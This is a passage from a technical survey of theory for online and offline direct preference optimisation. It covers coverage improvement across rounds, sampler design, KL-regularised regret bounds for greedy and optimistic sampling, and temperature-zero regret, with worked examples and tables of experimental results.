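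Fresh samples would not fix every fault of offline DPO. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that a broad family of losses, including DPO and IPO, cannot improve a model on prompts where it is weak without making it worse on prompts where it already matches an ideal policy. χPO without clipping also belongs to this family. These losses apply the same regularisation to both kinds of prompt. Generating the pairs online would not remove the trade-off, because DPO's ideal target does not depend on where the pairs come from. Hu and colleagues propose other offline losses that avoid the trade-off.

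Pessimism cannot supply information that the dataset lacks. In the decoy example, χPO settles on the decent response and earns about 0.5, because nothing in the data identifies the excellent one. An online learner with access to true preferences would at first write the decoy 96% of the time. After enough comparisons, the labels would show that its reward function was wrong, and the only alternative reward function would identify the excellent response. Its next policy would write that response 96% of the time and earn about 0.98. If the labels came from the same mistaken reward model, as they could in Swamy's experiments, the learner would continue to favour the decoy.

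## How one round of online DPO improves the data for the next

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the reference policy, but in online training the sampling policy changes after every round, and its coverage changes too. Kim and colleagues build their explanation on this change. If one batch of comparisons moves the policy closer to the optimal one, the next batch contains more comparisons between the responses that matter and so moves the policy closer still. They call this the coverage improvement principle, and it needs no deliberate exploration.

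### Why a better policy collects better comparisons

If the best response has probability p, and the two responses in a pair are sampled independently, then a fraction 2p(1 − p) of pairs compare it with a different response. This is about 2% at p = 0.01 and 50% at p = 0.5, so a batch of the same size gives about 25 times as many useful labels.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy produces the good one 1% of the time, and the optimal policy would produce it 50% of the time. At β = 0.1, this implies a reward gap of 0.46, so the good response wins 61% of comparisons. The learner has to estimate that gap from the comparison labels. The table shows the results for a learner that collects 10,000 new pairs in each round and fits DPO to only the newest batch, assuming it underestimates the gap by one standard error every time.

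| Round | Good response's probability during sampling | Useful pairs | Range of the next policy (one standard error either way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 200 | 19–81% |
| 2 | 19% | about 3,100 | 41–59% |
| 3 | 41% | about 4,800 | 43–57% |
| 4 | 43% | about 4,900 | 43–57% |

An offline learner with 30,000 pairs from the reference policy would have about 600 useful ones, and its range would be 30–70%. It would need about 240,000 pairs to match the online learner's third round.

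The online range stops narrowing after the third round. By then about half the pairs are useful, the most possible with two responses, but the labels are still random. A small β magnifies the remaining error. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.03 in the reward gap becomes 0.3 in the log-odds of the two responses.

### The linear softmax model

To prove a general result, Kim and colleagues use a policy with one weight for each of a response's d numerical features, φ(x, y):

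π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y)).

The features stay fixed, and only the weights θ change. The feature vector φ(x, y) has length at most 1, and θ has length at most R. Kim and colleagues assume that some weights θ* give the optimal policy exactly. The true reward is then β θ* · φ(x, y), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. For rewards of a given size, R therefore grows in proportion to 1/β.

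The coverage coefficient is a ratio of feature variation. In the two-response example, this variation is proportional to p(1 − p), so the reference policy's coefficient is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. The proof uses C(r), the largest coefficient of any policy whose weights lie within a distance r of θ*. C(r) is 1 at r = 0 and is at most e^(2r), because the probabilities that two policies at distance r assign to a response differ by at most that factor.

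### A lower bound for every offline method

Kim and colleagues first prove a limit on how accurately any method can learn the weights from n pairs sampled from the reference policy. For an unfavourable reference policy, the error is at least of order √(C(R)/n), ignoring factors that depend on d. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of C(R)/ε² pairs.

In the construction behind the bound, the reference policy gives almost all its probability to one response and divides the rest equally among d others. The optimal policy is nearly uniform. The learner has to detect small differences between the rare responses, but in most pairs both responses are the common one. The bound is on the information in the labels, so it applies to any offline algorithm.

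The result describes the worst case, and a real reference model may cover the optimal policy much better. If a different model generated the pairs, the bound would depend on that model's coverage instead of the reference policy's. The bound also concerns how accurately a learner recovers the whole optimal policy, which is a stricter goal than earning a high reward.

### How the confidence region shrinks

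The online learner begins with a region of radius R that must contain θ*. Each round reduces the radius as follows:

1. The current policy generates n pairs, and labels follow the true preference probabilities.
2. The learner minimises the DPO loss on this batch alone, with the penalty still measured from the original reference policy. (Measuring it from the latest policy can make repeated rounds collapse onto a single response.)
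3. With high probability, the new policy predicts preferences accurately on pairs like those in the batch. Its average squared error is of order d/n, up to a logarithm.
4. Accurate preferences imply accurate reward gaps. The logistic function is nearly flat at large gaps, so this step costs a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.
5. The coverage coefficient turns a small error on the sampling policy's responses into a bound on the error for the optimal policy's responses.
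6. If the optimal policy's responses vary enough in every direction of the feature space, a small error on them means that the new weights are close to θ*.

The outcome is a rule for the next radius,

r_next² = (A/n) · C(r),

where A combines d, β, the size of the rewards and a logarithm. A smaller radius guarantees better coverage, which makes the next radius smaller again.

For example, suppose R = 5, coverage is the worst possible, C(r) = e^(2r), and the batch is just large enough to halve the radius in the first round. The radius then falls from 5 to 2.5, 0.21, 0.021 and 0.017, while the coverage coefficient falls from about 22,000 to 148, 1.5 and 1.04. The largest proportional drops in the radius come in the second and third rounds, after the first has improved the coverage. Further rounds leave the radius at about 0.017.

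The convergence theorem has the same two phases. Let q be the factor, below 1, by which each round shrinks the radius at first. With rewards of bounded size (β about 1/R) and a large enough batch, the policy after K rounds satisfies

KL(π_K ‖ π_opt) ≤ the larger of R²q^(2K) and a noise term of order R²/n,

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the features. The first quantity falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The noise term depends only on the batch size, so extra rounds can't reduce it.

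### What the rounds cost

Kim and colleagues summarise the advantage of online DPO by comparing the factors that multiply the coverage coefficient, which are ln(1/ε) for online DPO and 1/ε² for offline learning. They call this difference an exponential separation. At ε = 0.01, the factors are about 4.6 and 10,000.

Those figures leave out label noise. The full result requires every batch to be at least as large as both C(R) and R²/ε², again ignoring constants and logarithms. The batch size needed for a given accuracy still scales with 1/ε² online, but coverage no longer multiplies that term.

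If R = 10, C(R) = 22,000 and ε = 0.01, an offline learner needs on the order of 220 million pairs, while the online batch size is one million. Only the last online batch has to be that large, and earlier ones can be smaller. The saving is therefore closer to a factor of 220 than to 2,200, the ratio of the two overheads. As the target error ε shrinks, the number of pairs grows as 1/ε² for both methods, so the ratio stays near C(R)/R².

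The first batch comes entirely from the reference policy, which has poor coverage, so it needs on the order of C(R) pairs before the learner can improve at all. In bad cases C(R) is exponential in R. Online DPO still needs this many pairs at the start, but it doesn't need that many again for every gain in accuracy.

The constants are also too large for the theorem to predict the size of a real training run. With only ten features and βR = 1, they multiply the required batch size by at least 280,000. A language model has far more features, and they change during training.

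The proof suggests how to divide a fixed number of labels. If coverage worsens faster than the square of the distance from θ*, the first batch must be large because coverage is poor, and the last because noise limits accuracy. The batches in between can shrink geometrically.

Noise disappears if the learner receives reward differences instead of random wins and losses. In the linear model, d sufficiently varied pairs would then determine θ* exactly, so online rounds would be unnecessary. For more general models, Kim and colleagues prove that the error of online training on reward differences falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, until errors in the reward model prevent further improvement.

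### The language-model experiments

The team first tested summarisation with Pythia-1.4B, using a larger Pythia reward model as the labeller and GPT-5 mini as the judge. The online learner generated new pairs in each of five rounds, while the offline learner made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Across five runs, the online learner kept improving, but the offline learner levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. The team published these results only as plots.

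The chat experiments used UltraFeedback prompts to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model as the labeller. They compared DPO with preference distillation, which, like Mistral's method, uses estimated win probabilities as labels. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | DPO (%) | Preference distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 32.0 |
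| Offline, three passes | 41.3 | 36.5 |
| Online, round 1 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Online, round 2 | 43.2 | 41.4 |
| Online, round 3 | 45.4 | 44.0 |

Online DPO finished about 4 points ahead of offline DPO, and online distillation finished about 7.5 points ahead of offline distillation. The online advantage came without a clear loss of general ability. On six standard benchmarks, online DPO's final scores were within about 1.6 points of offline DPO's, and some were higher.

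These results agree with the theory but are a weak test of it. The team did not measure coverage or the distance from the optimal policy, and almost any explanation of the online advantage predicts improvement from round to round. In the summarisation runs, the online learner also received about five times as many distinct labelled pairs. A fair test of the theorem would give both learners the same number of labels.

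The distillation results don't clearly show the predicted benefit of removing label noise. Online distillation finished 1.4 points behind online DPO with the length correction and 0.6 points ahead without it. Label noise was probably not the main limit on DPO in these runs.

### Choosing pairs by experimental design

If informative comparisons are what matter, a learner could choose them deliberately instead of relying on its policy to produce them. Kim and colleagues do this with a G-optimal design, a statistical method that picks measurements to minimise the largest uncertainty in any prediction. Because a preference label depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, they first find the best distribution over responses for each prompt, then decide how often to use each prompt.

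The learner can compute this design before training begins. In both rounds, it samples from an equal mixture of the design and its current policy. In the first round, the design keeps the error small for every possible response, which gives the new policy good coverage. In the second round, samples from that policy give more precise measurements of the responses that the optimal policy favours. Each round uses on the order of dR²/ε² pairs, with no coverage factor.

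In the two-response example, the design gives each response a probability of 50%. Mixing the design equally with the reference policy raises the good response's probability to 25.5%, so about 38% of the first batch is useful instead of 2%.

In the linear model, informative pairs matter more than on-policy ones at the start, when the policy rarely produces the comparisons it needs. On-policy pairs become valuable later. The proof's steps imply that after the design's first round, the error on the optimal policy's responses could be up to d times the target ε. The second round removes that factor. Reaching the same guarantee with the design alone could take up to d² times as many pairs.

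This sampler would be difficult to apply to a language model because it requires a known set of features and, for every prompt, a separate optimisation over all possible responses. It also ignores quality, so judges may have to compare strange texts chosen for their extreme features. If the linear model describes those texts badly, we may learn little about ordinary responses from the labels. Kim and colleagues did not test the sampler on a language model.

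### How the sampler affects gradient descent

The linear theory conflicts with part of Google DeepMind's evidence. It predicts that pairs from a policy close to the optimum are excellent data, even for an offline learner that starts at the reference policy, but Tang's offline learner barely improved when both responses came from a strong online policy. That policy may still have been far from the true optimum. The theorem also assumes that every round finds the exact minimum of the loss, while real training takes a limited number of gradient steps. Two other teams have studied how the choice of pairs affects those steps.

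Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the effect of a single step on one response. When each response has its own parameter, the change in β log(π/π_ref) is approximately

2α · p(y) · (true win rate − win rate implied by the policy) · (sensitivity)²,

where α is the step size, p(y) is how often the response appears in the pairs, and sensitivity is how strongly its log-ratio depends on its parameter. If the policy underrates two responses equally, and one appears 50 times as often, that one receives 50 times the push. Online training can therefore reinforce itself: as a good response becomes more likely, it appears more often and the signal for it becomes stronger. The push stops when the implied win rate matches the true one.

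As in the gibberish example, training doesn't directly change the probability of a response that is missing from the pairs. This may explain Tang's result. Pairs from a distant policy show which of two responses is better when the model rarely writes either, but training on them doesn't directly lower the probability of the responses it still writes.

The formula is less reliable for language models, because the same parameters determine the probability of every response. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained a model on one pair, the probability of a response similar to the winner also rose. A training step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many winning responses, which they attribute partly to such similarities between responses.

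The paper also studies the effect of better samples in a simple model where each response is a number. The policy draws responses from a normal distribution, and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target. One response in each pair is the best of K samples, and the other is an ordinary sample. If the policy's average is three standard deviations from the target and K is very large, each pair carries about five times as much information about the policy's parameters as two ordinary samples would. When the average is close to the target, best-of-K pairs carry at least 25% less information than ordinary pairs, because the selected responses vary too little. Selecting better responses therefore helps most early in training, when the policy is still far from the target.

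The team's language-model experiment found modest gains. The team started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and replaced the winning responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the model's own samples. The resulting model beat one trained on the original dataset in 52.7% of comparisons. A second-round model, trained with winners from the improved model, beat the first-round model in 52.1% of comparisons and the original in 58.6%. The last figure also reflects an additional round of training, so better samples may not account for all of it.

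Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how quickly gradient descent reduces the error in the policy's implied reward gaps, assuming exact gradients and a separate score for each response. When pairs are sampled uniformly from all responses, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T, and a three-response example shows that uniform sampling cannot in general beat a geometric rate. A mixed sampler guided by the policy's own log-ratios reduces the bound to 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bounds are about 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler.

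The improvement comes from correcting for the shape of the logistic function. An error in a large reward gap changes the predicted preference less than the same error in a small gap, so DPO corrects it more slowly. The mixed sampler compensates by choosing pairs with large gaps more often. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal adjustment is small, with a pair whose gap is 1 appearing about 27% more often than a pair with no gap. With a suitable step size, the main part of the error then cancels, leaving only a term proportional to the square of the error. When the gradients are noisy, Shi and colleagues guarantee only that the error falls to about 14 times the noise level.

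This faster rate does not explain the advantage of ordinary online DPO, because their classification treats sampling both responses from the current policy as uniform sampling, just like sampling both from the reference policy. Switching from the reference policy to the current one changes which responses the learner estimates accurately. They prove that the shortfall in the KL-regularised objective is at most the average error over pairs with one response from the optimal policy and one from the current policy. Fresh samples focus training more on responses that the current policy generates.

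Their experiments compare the samplers on two sets of prompts. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results. The table gives average win rates against the starting model on test prompts after three rounds.

| Source of the pairs | Safe-RLHF (%) | Iterative-Prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| One from each | 78.7 | 82.1 |
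| Mixed sampler | 80.7 | 84.4 |

Sampling from the current policy instead of the reference policy raised the win rate by about 5 points on both sets. The mixed sampler added another 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, where its results varied by 1.7 points between runs. All the methods had the same computation budget, so a difference in the number of labels is less likely to explain these gains than those in the summarisation runs.

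## Greedy sampling and logarithmic regret: what the KL penalty does for exploration

In Kim and colleagues' account, online DPO improves its own data without seeking out responses whose quality is uncertain. Not seeking them out would be a mistake in an ordinary bandit problem, but the KL penalty changes this. Several papers since 2025 have worked out how it does so and what the drawbacks are.

### Why ordinary bandits need optimism

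Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise. The second action is better by 0.1 on average. A greedy learner tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. In 40% of cases the better action gives 0 on its first trial, so its average stays at 0 and the learner never returns to it. Over 10,000 rounds the expected loss is at least about 0.4 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 400, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

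Optimistic algorithms add a bonus that shrinks as the learner gathers evidence. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard bonus √(2 log(TK/δ)/n), where K is the number of actions, n is the number of times the learner has tried this action, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. An action that did badly once still has a large bonus, so the learner tries it again.

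Even so, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(KT). With two actions, the average of n trials is typically wrong by about 1/√n, so 10,000 rounds aren't enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.01. The learner takes the worse action in a sizeable share of rounds and loses 0.01 each time, so its total loss is of the order of 100, or √T. A larger gap increases the loss from each mistake but takes fewer rounds to detect, and a smaller gap reduces the loss from each mistake.

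### Why small errors cost less under the penalty

A KL-regularised learner never has to commit to one response. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their true rewards differ by g. A learner that gets the ranking backwards, and believes the worse response is better by g, gives the better response a probability of σ(−ηg) instead of σ(ηg). The shortfall in the KL-regularised objective, KL(π ‖ π_opt)/η, then works out as

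g · tanh(ηg/2).

The function tanh(z) is close to z when z is small and close to 1 when z is large, so the shortfall is about ηg²/2 for small gaps. In an ordinary bandit problem, the same mistake produces a shortfall of g.

| Reward gap | Ordinary loss | KL-regularised loss, η = 2 | KL-regularised loss, η = 10 | KL-regularised loss, η = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.1 |
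| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |

At η = 2, an error a tenth as large causes a hundredth as much regret, but at η = 1,000 the KL penalty is so weak that the larger gaps cause as much regret as they would without it.

The same holds for any number of responses. Let e be the error in the estimated reward, and move gradually from the true reward to the estimate by setting r_s = r + s · e, with s running from 0 to 1. If π_s is the optimal policy for r_s, then differentiating KL(π_s ‖ π_opt)/η shows that the shortfall grows at the rate

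η · s · Var_s(e),

where Var_s(e) is the variance of the error over responses from π_s. This rate is zero at s = 0, so the first small departures from the truth cost almost nothing. A variance is never larger than the average square, so for some policy π_s between the optimal policy and the learned policy π,

J(π_opt) − J(π) ≤ η · E_s[e²].

With steady data, the squared error after t rounds is of order 1/t, so the unsquared error is of order 1/√t. Summed over T rounds, 1/t gives about ln T and 1/√t gives about 2√T. These sums are about 9.2 and 200 at 10,000 rounds, and about 13.8 and 2,000 at a million.

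Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, used this mechanism to prove the first logarithmic regret bound for the standard online problem. Earlier proofs dropped the part of the calculation that involves the KL penalty and summed the errors rather than their squares, which gave a √T bound. An earlier logarithmic-type guarantee kept the squared error but assumed that the reference policy already covered every response well.

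The inequality measures the error on responses from π_s, but the learner collects data from its current policy. Zhao and colleagues solve this by adding an optimism bonus, which with high probability makes the estimated reward at least as high as the true one for every response. Under that condition, the current policy can replace π_s in the inequality. Their proof therefore relies on the bonus as well as the KL penalty to get logarithmic regret. They also assume that the learner sees a noisy numerical reward for each response, not a comparison between two.

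Logarithmic regret also depends on the benchmark. Ji and colleagues point out that an algorithm with logarithmic KL-regularised regret may still have poor ordinary regret. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimal regularised policy has an average reward of 0.53, while always giving C would have a reward of 1. A learner that followed the regularised policy for 10,000 rounds would have no KL-regularised regret, but its total reward would be about 4,700 lower than if it had always given C. Temperature-zero regret avoids this problem because it evaluates only the response with the highest learned reward.

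### The greedy algorithm

Wu and colleagues removed the bonus and extended the result to comparisons. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the reference policy as the current policy.
2. Draw a prompt. Sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
3. Observe which response the judge prefers.
4. Fit the reward function to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
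5. Make the optimal KL-regularised policy for that reward function the current policy, and return to step 2.

The second response gives every comparison a fixed baseline. Adding a constant to all the estimated rewards doesn't change the policy, so the learner needs only the difference between a response's reward and the reference policy's average reward. The learner also keeps getting comparisons with typical reference responses, however far the current policy has moved.

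Common practice differs from this. Online DPO usually samples both responses from the current policy, and developers take a limited number of gradient steps on recent batches instead of fitting all past data exactly after each comparison. The theorems also assume that the true reward function is in a finite class (realizability) and that the learner can search that class completely. Of these differences, the choice of second response may matter least in practice. In the experiments of Shi, Zhou and Du, pairs with one response from each policy did about as well as pairs with both from the current policy.

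### The bounded ratio to the reference policy

Without a bonus, some other property has to connect the learner's data to the responses that matter. Wu and colleagues find it in the formula for the optimal policy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor exp(ηr) lies between 1 and exp(η), and so does the normalising constant Z(x). Every policy that could be optimal for some reward function therefore satisfies

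exp(−η) ≤ π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(η).

In the earlier example with η = 2, the ratios were 0.46, 1.26 and 3.43, well inside the permitted range of 0.14 to 7.39.

Such a policy can still give any response that the reference policy sometimes gives, however wrong its estimates are, whereas the greedy learner in the ordinary bandit problem abandoned the better action.

The bounded ratio also removes the need for optimism in the proof by Zhao and colleagues. The probabilities that any two candidate policies assign to a response differ by a factor of at most exp(2η), so the average squared error under π_s is at most exp(2η) times the average under the current policy. The learner explores through the randomness of the policy, but this argument adds an exponential factor to the bound.

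Learning from comparisons instead of numerical rewards adds only a constant factor in this setting. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between two rewards is at most 1, and the logistic function is still fairly steep over that range. A small error in the predicted preference therefore implies a small error in the reward gap. Kim and colleagues allow larger rewards, so the same step adds an exponential factor in their analysis.

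### Preferences without a reward function

The result also covers judges whose choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Since no reward function then describes the preferences, Wu and colleagues use a game between two policies, with the value

P(π₁ beats π₂) − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

The first player chooses a policy to raise this value, and the second chooses one to lower it. The game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. This policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(η × the chance that it beats a response drawn from the equilibrium policy). That chance lies between 0 and 1, so the ratio of the equilibrium policy to the reference policy is bounded here too.

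In steps 4 and 5, the learner fits a preference function instead of a reward function and uses that function's equilibrium policy. Its regret measures how well each policy does against that policy's strongest opponent. Greedy sampling again achieves regret of order log T. The best earlier result for general preferences implied regret of order √T and needed optimism.

To check the theory, the team ran simulations with six possible actions, five-dimensional features and η = 1, repeating each run five times. Greedy sampling's regret grew at almost the same rate as that of optimistic methods but ended slightly higher. For general preferences, the optimistic method from earlier work was too hard to compute, so the team approximated it by choosing the second response through a small tournament. Runs with η = 2 and η = 3 also converged. These values of η correspond to β between 0.33 and 1, a much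 stronger penalty than the β = 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues use by default, so the exponential factor is smaller in these simulations than it would be at that default.

### How large the exponential factor is

The main theorem gives regret of order exp(η) · log T, multiplied by terms for the complexity of the reward class. At β = 0.1 and T = 10,000, exp(10) × ln T is about 203,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, a candidate policy can lose at most 2 per round, so a learner that never improved would have regret of at most 20,000. The bound is therefore uninformative at this setting. Even if every other factor were 1, it would fall below √T = 100 only for η under 2.4, or β above 0.42.

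The proof contains a larger factor than the theorem displays. For the Bradley-Terry model it gives

regret ≤ 4η · exp(2η + 1) · D · log(MT/δ),

where M is the number of candidate reward functions and D is their eluder dimension, a measure of how often new responses can surprise the learner. With D = 1 and the terms M and δ left out, this bound would need about 700 billion rounds at η = 10 before it fell below 2 per round. For general preferences the leading factor is of order η³ · exp(9η), or about 10⁴² at the same η.

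The full online bound is also no better than the offline one. The offline guarantee for pairs from the reference policy contains almost the same factor, 6η · exp(2η + 1), and has no eluder dimension. Offline learning benefits from the squared error too, since this error is of order 1/n after n comparisons. Logarithmic regret therefore explains how online DPO could do well without a bonus, but not why it does better than offline DPO. Kim and colleagues' argument about coverage addresses that question more directly.

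Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is unavoidable for greedy sampling or whether a better proof could remove it. A later lower bound, on a problem with only two responses, partly resolves this question for online DPO.

### Regret without the eluder dimension

The eluder dimension has an exact definition. For a new prompt and response, take two candidate reward functions r₁ and r₂ and compute

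|r₁ − r₂| on the new response ÷ √(λ + the sum of (r₁ − r₂)² over past data),

where λ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty U is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. It is large when two functions that agreed on the past data disagree about the new response. The eluder dimension D is the largest possible total of min(1, U²) over T rounds, for any sequence of prompts and responses.

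If rewards are linear in d features, D is only of order d log T, but it can be far larger for less structured classes. Suppose exactly one of a million responses is good, and each candidate reward function labels a different one as good. Testing one response then gives almost no information about the others, so D is about a million, even though the logarithm of the number of functions is only about 14.

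Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a bound for greedy sampling that doesn't contain D at all. With numerical rewards, the proof has three steps:

1. The shortfall in round t is at most η times the average squared error under some candidate policy π_s, as before.
2. The current estimate has a small total squared error over all the policies that generated the past data, at most 72 · log(2MT³/δ). Each of those policies is within a factor of exp(2η) of π_s. Averaging over the t − 1 past rounds shows that the error under π_s is at most exp(2η) · 72 · log(2MT³/δ)/(t − 1).
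3. Adding up 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives at most 1 + ln T.

The regret is therefore of order η · exp(2η) · log T · log(MT/δ). Earlier proofs needed the eluder dimension because the next response might be unlike anything in the data. Here the ratio is bounded, so every past round had some chance of producing any response the learner might now favour.

In the example with a million responses, if the reference policy is uniform and η = 1, the optimal policy gives the good response with a probability of less than three in a million, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing. At η = 13.8, the optimal policy gives it about half the time, and any learner needs on the order of a million samples to find it. Since exp(13.8) is also about a million, a bound that leaves out the eluder dimension must include some exponential dependence on η. The bound for optimism is also large in this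 problem, because it contains the eluder dimension, which is a million.

Wang and colleagues obtain the same order of regret for comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. For general preferences, they reduce the factor from η³ · exp(9η) to η · exp(3η) without the eluder dimension, or to η · exp(η) with it. They do this by directly calculating the KL divergence between the learned policy and its strongest opponent.

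### When optimism has the better bound

The optimistic algorithm of Zhao and colleagues has regret of order η · D · log(MT/δ), where D is the eluder dimension, with no factor exponential in η. Ignoring constants, greedy sampling with numerical rewards has the better bound when D exceeds exp(2η) · ln T. At T = 10,000, this threshold is about 68 for η = 1, 500 for η = 2 and 4.5 billion for η = 10. Wang and colleagues also construct optimistic algorithms that learn from comparisons without the exponential factor, so the factor isn't inevitable when learning from preferences.

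A better upper bound doesn't guarantee better performance, so the team compared greedy sampling with optimism in a simulation with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, with numerical rewards and η between 0.5 and 2,000, greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate η. Optimism did better when η was large enough to make the KL penalty very weak, because the greedy policy then concentrated on one response and could keep choosing a bad one.

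Even where optimism has the better bound, language model developers may have to use greedy sampling because the bonus is so hard to compute.

### Strong and weak penalties

The formula g · tanh(ηg/2) suggests that the logarithm disappears when η is large enough. Ji and colleagues find the boundary for multi-armed bandits, which have no prompt and a separate reward for each of K actions. The hardest gap to detect in T rounds is about √(K/T). If η times this gap is well below 1, the regret from a mistake is about η times the gap squared. If the product is well above 1, the regret from a mistake is about the same as in an ordinary bandit problem. The boundary is therefore at η = √(T/K).

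| | Strong penalty, η below √(T/K) | Weak penalty, η above √(T/K) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of an optimistic algorithm | At most of order ηK log² T | At most of order √(KT log T) |
| Regret that no algorithm can avoid | Of order ηK log(T/(η²K)) | Of order √(KT), up to a factor of log K |

With 10,000 rounds and 100 actions, the boundary is at η = 10, the DPO default. With a million rounds, it moves to η = 100. A fixed penalty that is weak in a short run therefore becomes strong in a long one, because regret becomes logarithmic only after the learner can estimate the rewards accurately enough for its errors to add little regret.

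The lower bound for strong penalties needed a new construction. In the usual one, two problems differ in the reward of a single action. A strong penalty towards a uniform reference policy keeps that action's probability near 1/K, so misjudging it causes only a very small loss. The new construction makes the rewards of half the actions uncertain, so that the small losses add up.

They also ran the optimistic algorithm for a million rounds with four actions. Without the KL penalty, the worst regret over a range of reward gaps grew like √T. With η between 5 and 500, regret growth slowed over time, and it slowed more at smaller η.

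These results do not transfer numerically to language models. If every possible text counts as a separate action, K is so large that the boundary is practically at zero and √(KT) far exceeds the number of rounds. Useful bounds would have to depend mostly on structure shared among responses, as they do in the linear model of Kim and colleagues. The upper bounds in the table are for an optimistic algorithm, whereas the lower bounds also apply to greedy sampling.

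### When the reward class is wrong

All the logarithmic bounds so far assume realizability. If no candidate reward function is exactly right, the squared error can't fall to zero, and the learner keeps paying for what remains. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, measure the problem by ζ, the largest error over all prompts and responses that the best candidate makes. For an optimistic algorithm with numerical rewards, they prove that the regret is at most of order

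η · [D · log(MT/δ) + T · ζ²].

The second term grows in proportion to T, so the regret is no longer logarithmic. Because the error is squared, the term stays small when the class contains a nearly correct candidate. At η = 10 and T = 10,000, the term is 10 if the best candidate's largest error is 0.01, and 1,000 if it is 0.1.

The algorithm adds ζ to its bonus, so the user has to specify in advance how wrong the class is. If the true value is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with several values of ζ and choosing between them. They leave comparisons and occasional very large reward errors for future work. Other research suggests that the KL penalty may not protect the learner when such errors occur. Their algorithm also computes the exact optimal policy for each estimated reward, so the bound doesn't cover a limited policy class, the other kind of misspecification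 that Shi, Song and colleagues studied.

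## Finding the best response without learning the whole policy

A logarithmic bound still allows total regret to grow without limit, which seems pessimistic given how quickly greedy methods work in practice. In a paper published in April 2026 and since revised, Kang attributes the mismatch to what the bound measures. KL-regularised regret reaches zero only when the learner has recovered every probability in the optimal policy. Using a learned reward to pick one response from several candidates only requires ranking the best one first, which a learner may manage much sooner.

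### Temperature-zero regret

Consider only the responses that the reference policy can produce. Let y*(x) be the one with the highest true reward and ŷ(x) the one with the highest learned reward. Kang defines the temperature-zero regret of a learned reward r̂ as

G(r̂) = E[r(x, y*(x)) − r(x, ŷ(x))],

where the average runs over prompts. It is zero whenever the learned reward ranks the best response first, however inaccurate its values are otherwise.

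In the three-response example, the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. A learner that estimates them as 0, 0.3 and 0.4 ranks C first, so its temperature-zero regret is zero, although its KL-regularised regret at η = 2 is about 0.05. A learner that estimates them as 0, 0.76 and 0.74 has slightly less KL-regularised regret, about 0.04, but it ranks B first, so its temperature-zero regret is 0.5.

Bandit researchers study a similar quantity called simple regret, which counts only the learner's final choice. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) points out that poor earlier choices do not contribute to it, so a learner that minimises it can explore freely. Kang adds up temperature-zero regret over all the rounds. This total is what the learner would have lost by giving its top-ranked response in every round, though it actually samples its responses from a random policy.

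There is a trade-off between the two kinds of learning. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, gives the inequality

simple regret ≥ exp(−C × cumulative regret)

for some constant C. Simple regret can therefore fall exponentially with the number of rounds only if ordinary cumulative regret grows at least in proportion to that number. Greedy KL-regularised sampling meets this condition because it never stops sampling mediocre responses, which cost reward but keep providing information.

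### Why ranking can be easier than matching probabilities

Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and their true rewards differ by 0.2. The better one wins 55% of comparisons. After n comparisons between them, the learner gets the ranking wrong only if the worse response has won more often. At η = 2 the expected regrets are approximately:

| Comparisons | Chance of a wrong ranking | Temperature-zero regret | KL-regularised regret |
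|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 0.032 | 0.0097 |
| 400 | 2.3% | 0.0045 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.00015 | 0.00097 |
| 2,500 | 0.00003% | 0.00000005 | 0.00039 |

KL-regularised regret falls as 1/n because every error in the estimated gap changes the policy's probabilities. Temperature-zero regret starts higher but then falls exponentially, because only an error large enough to reverse the ranking changes which response the policy picks.

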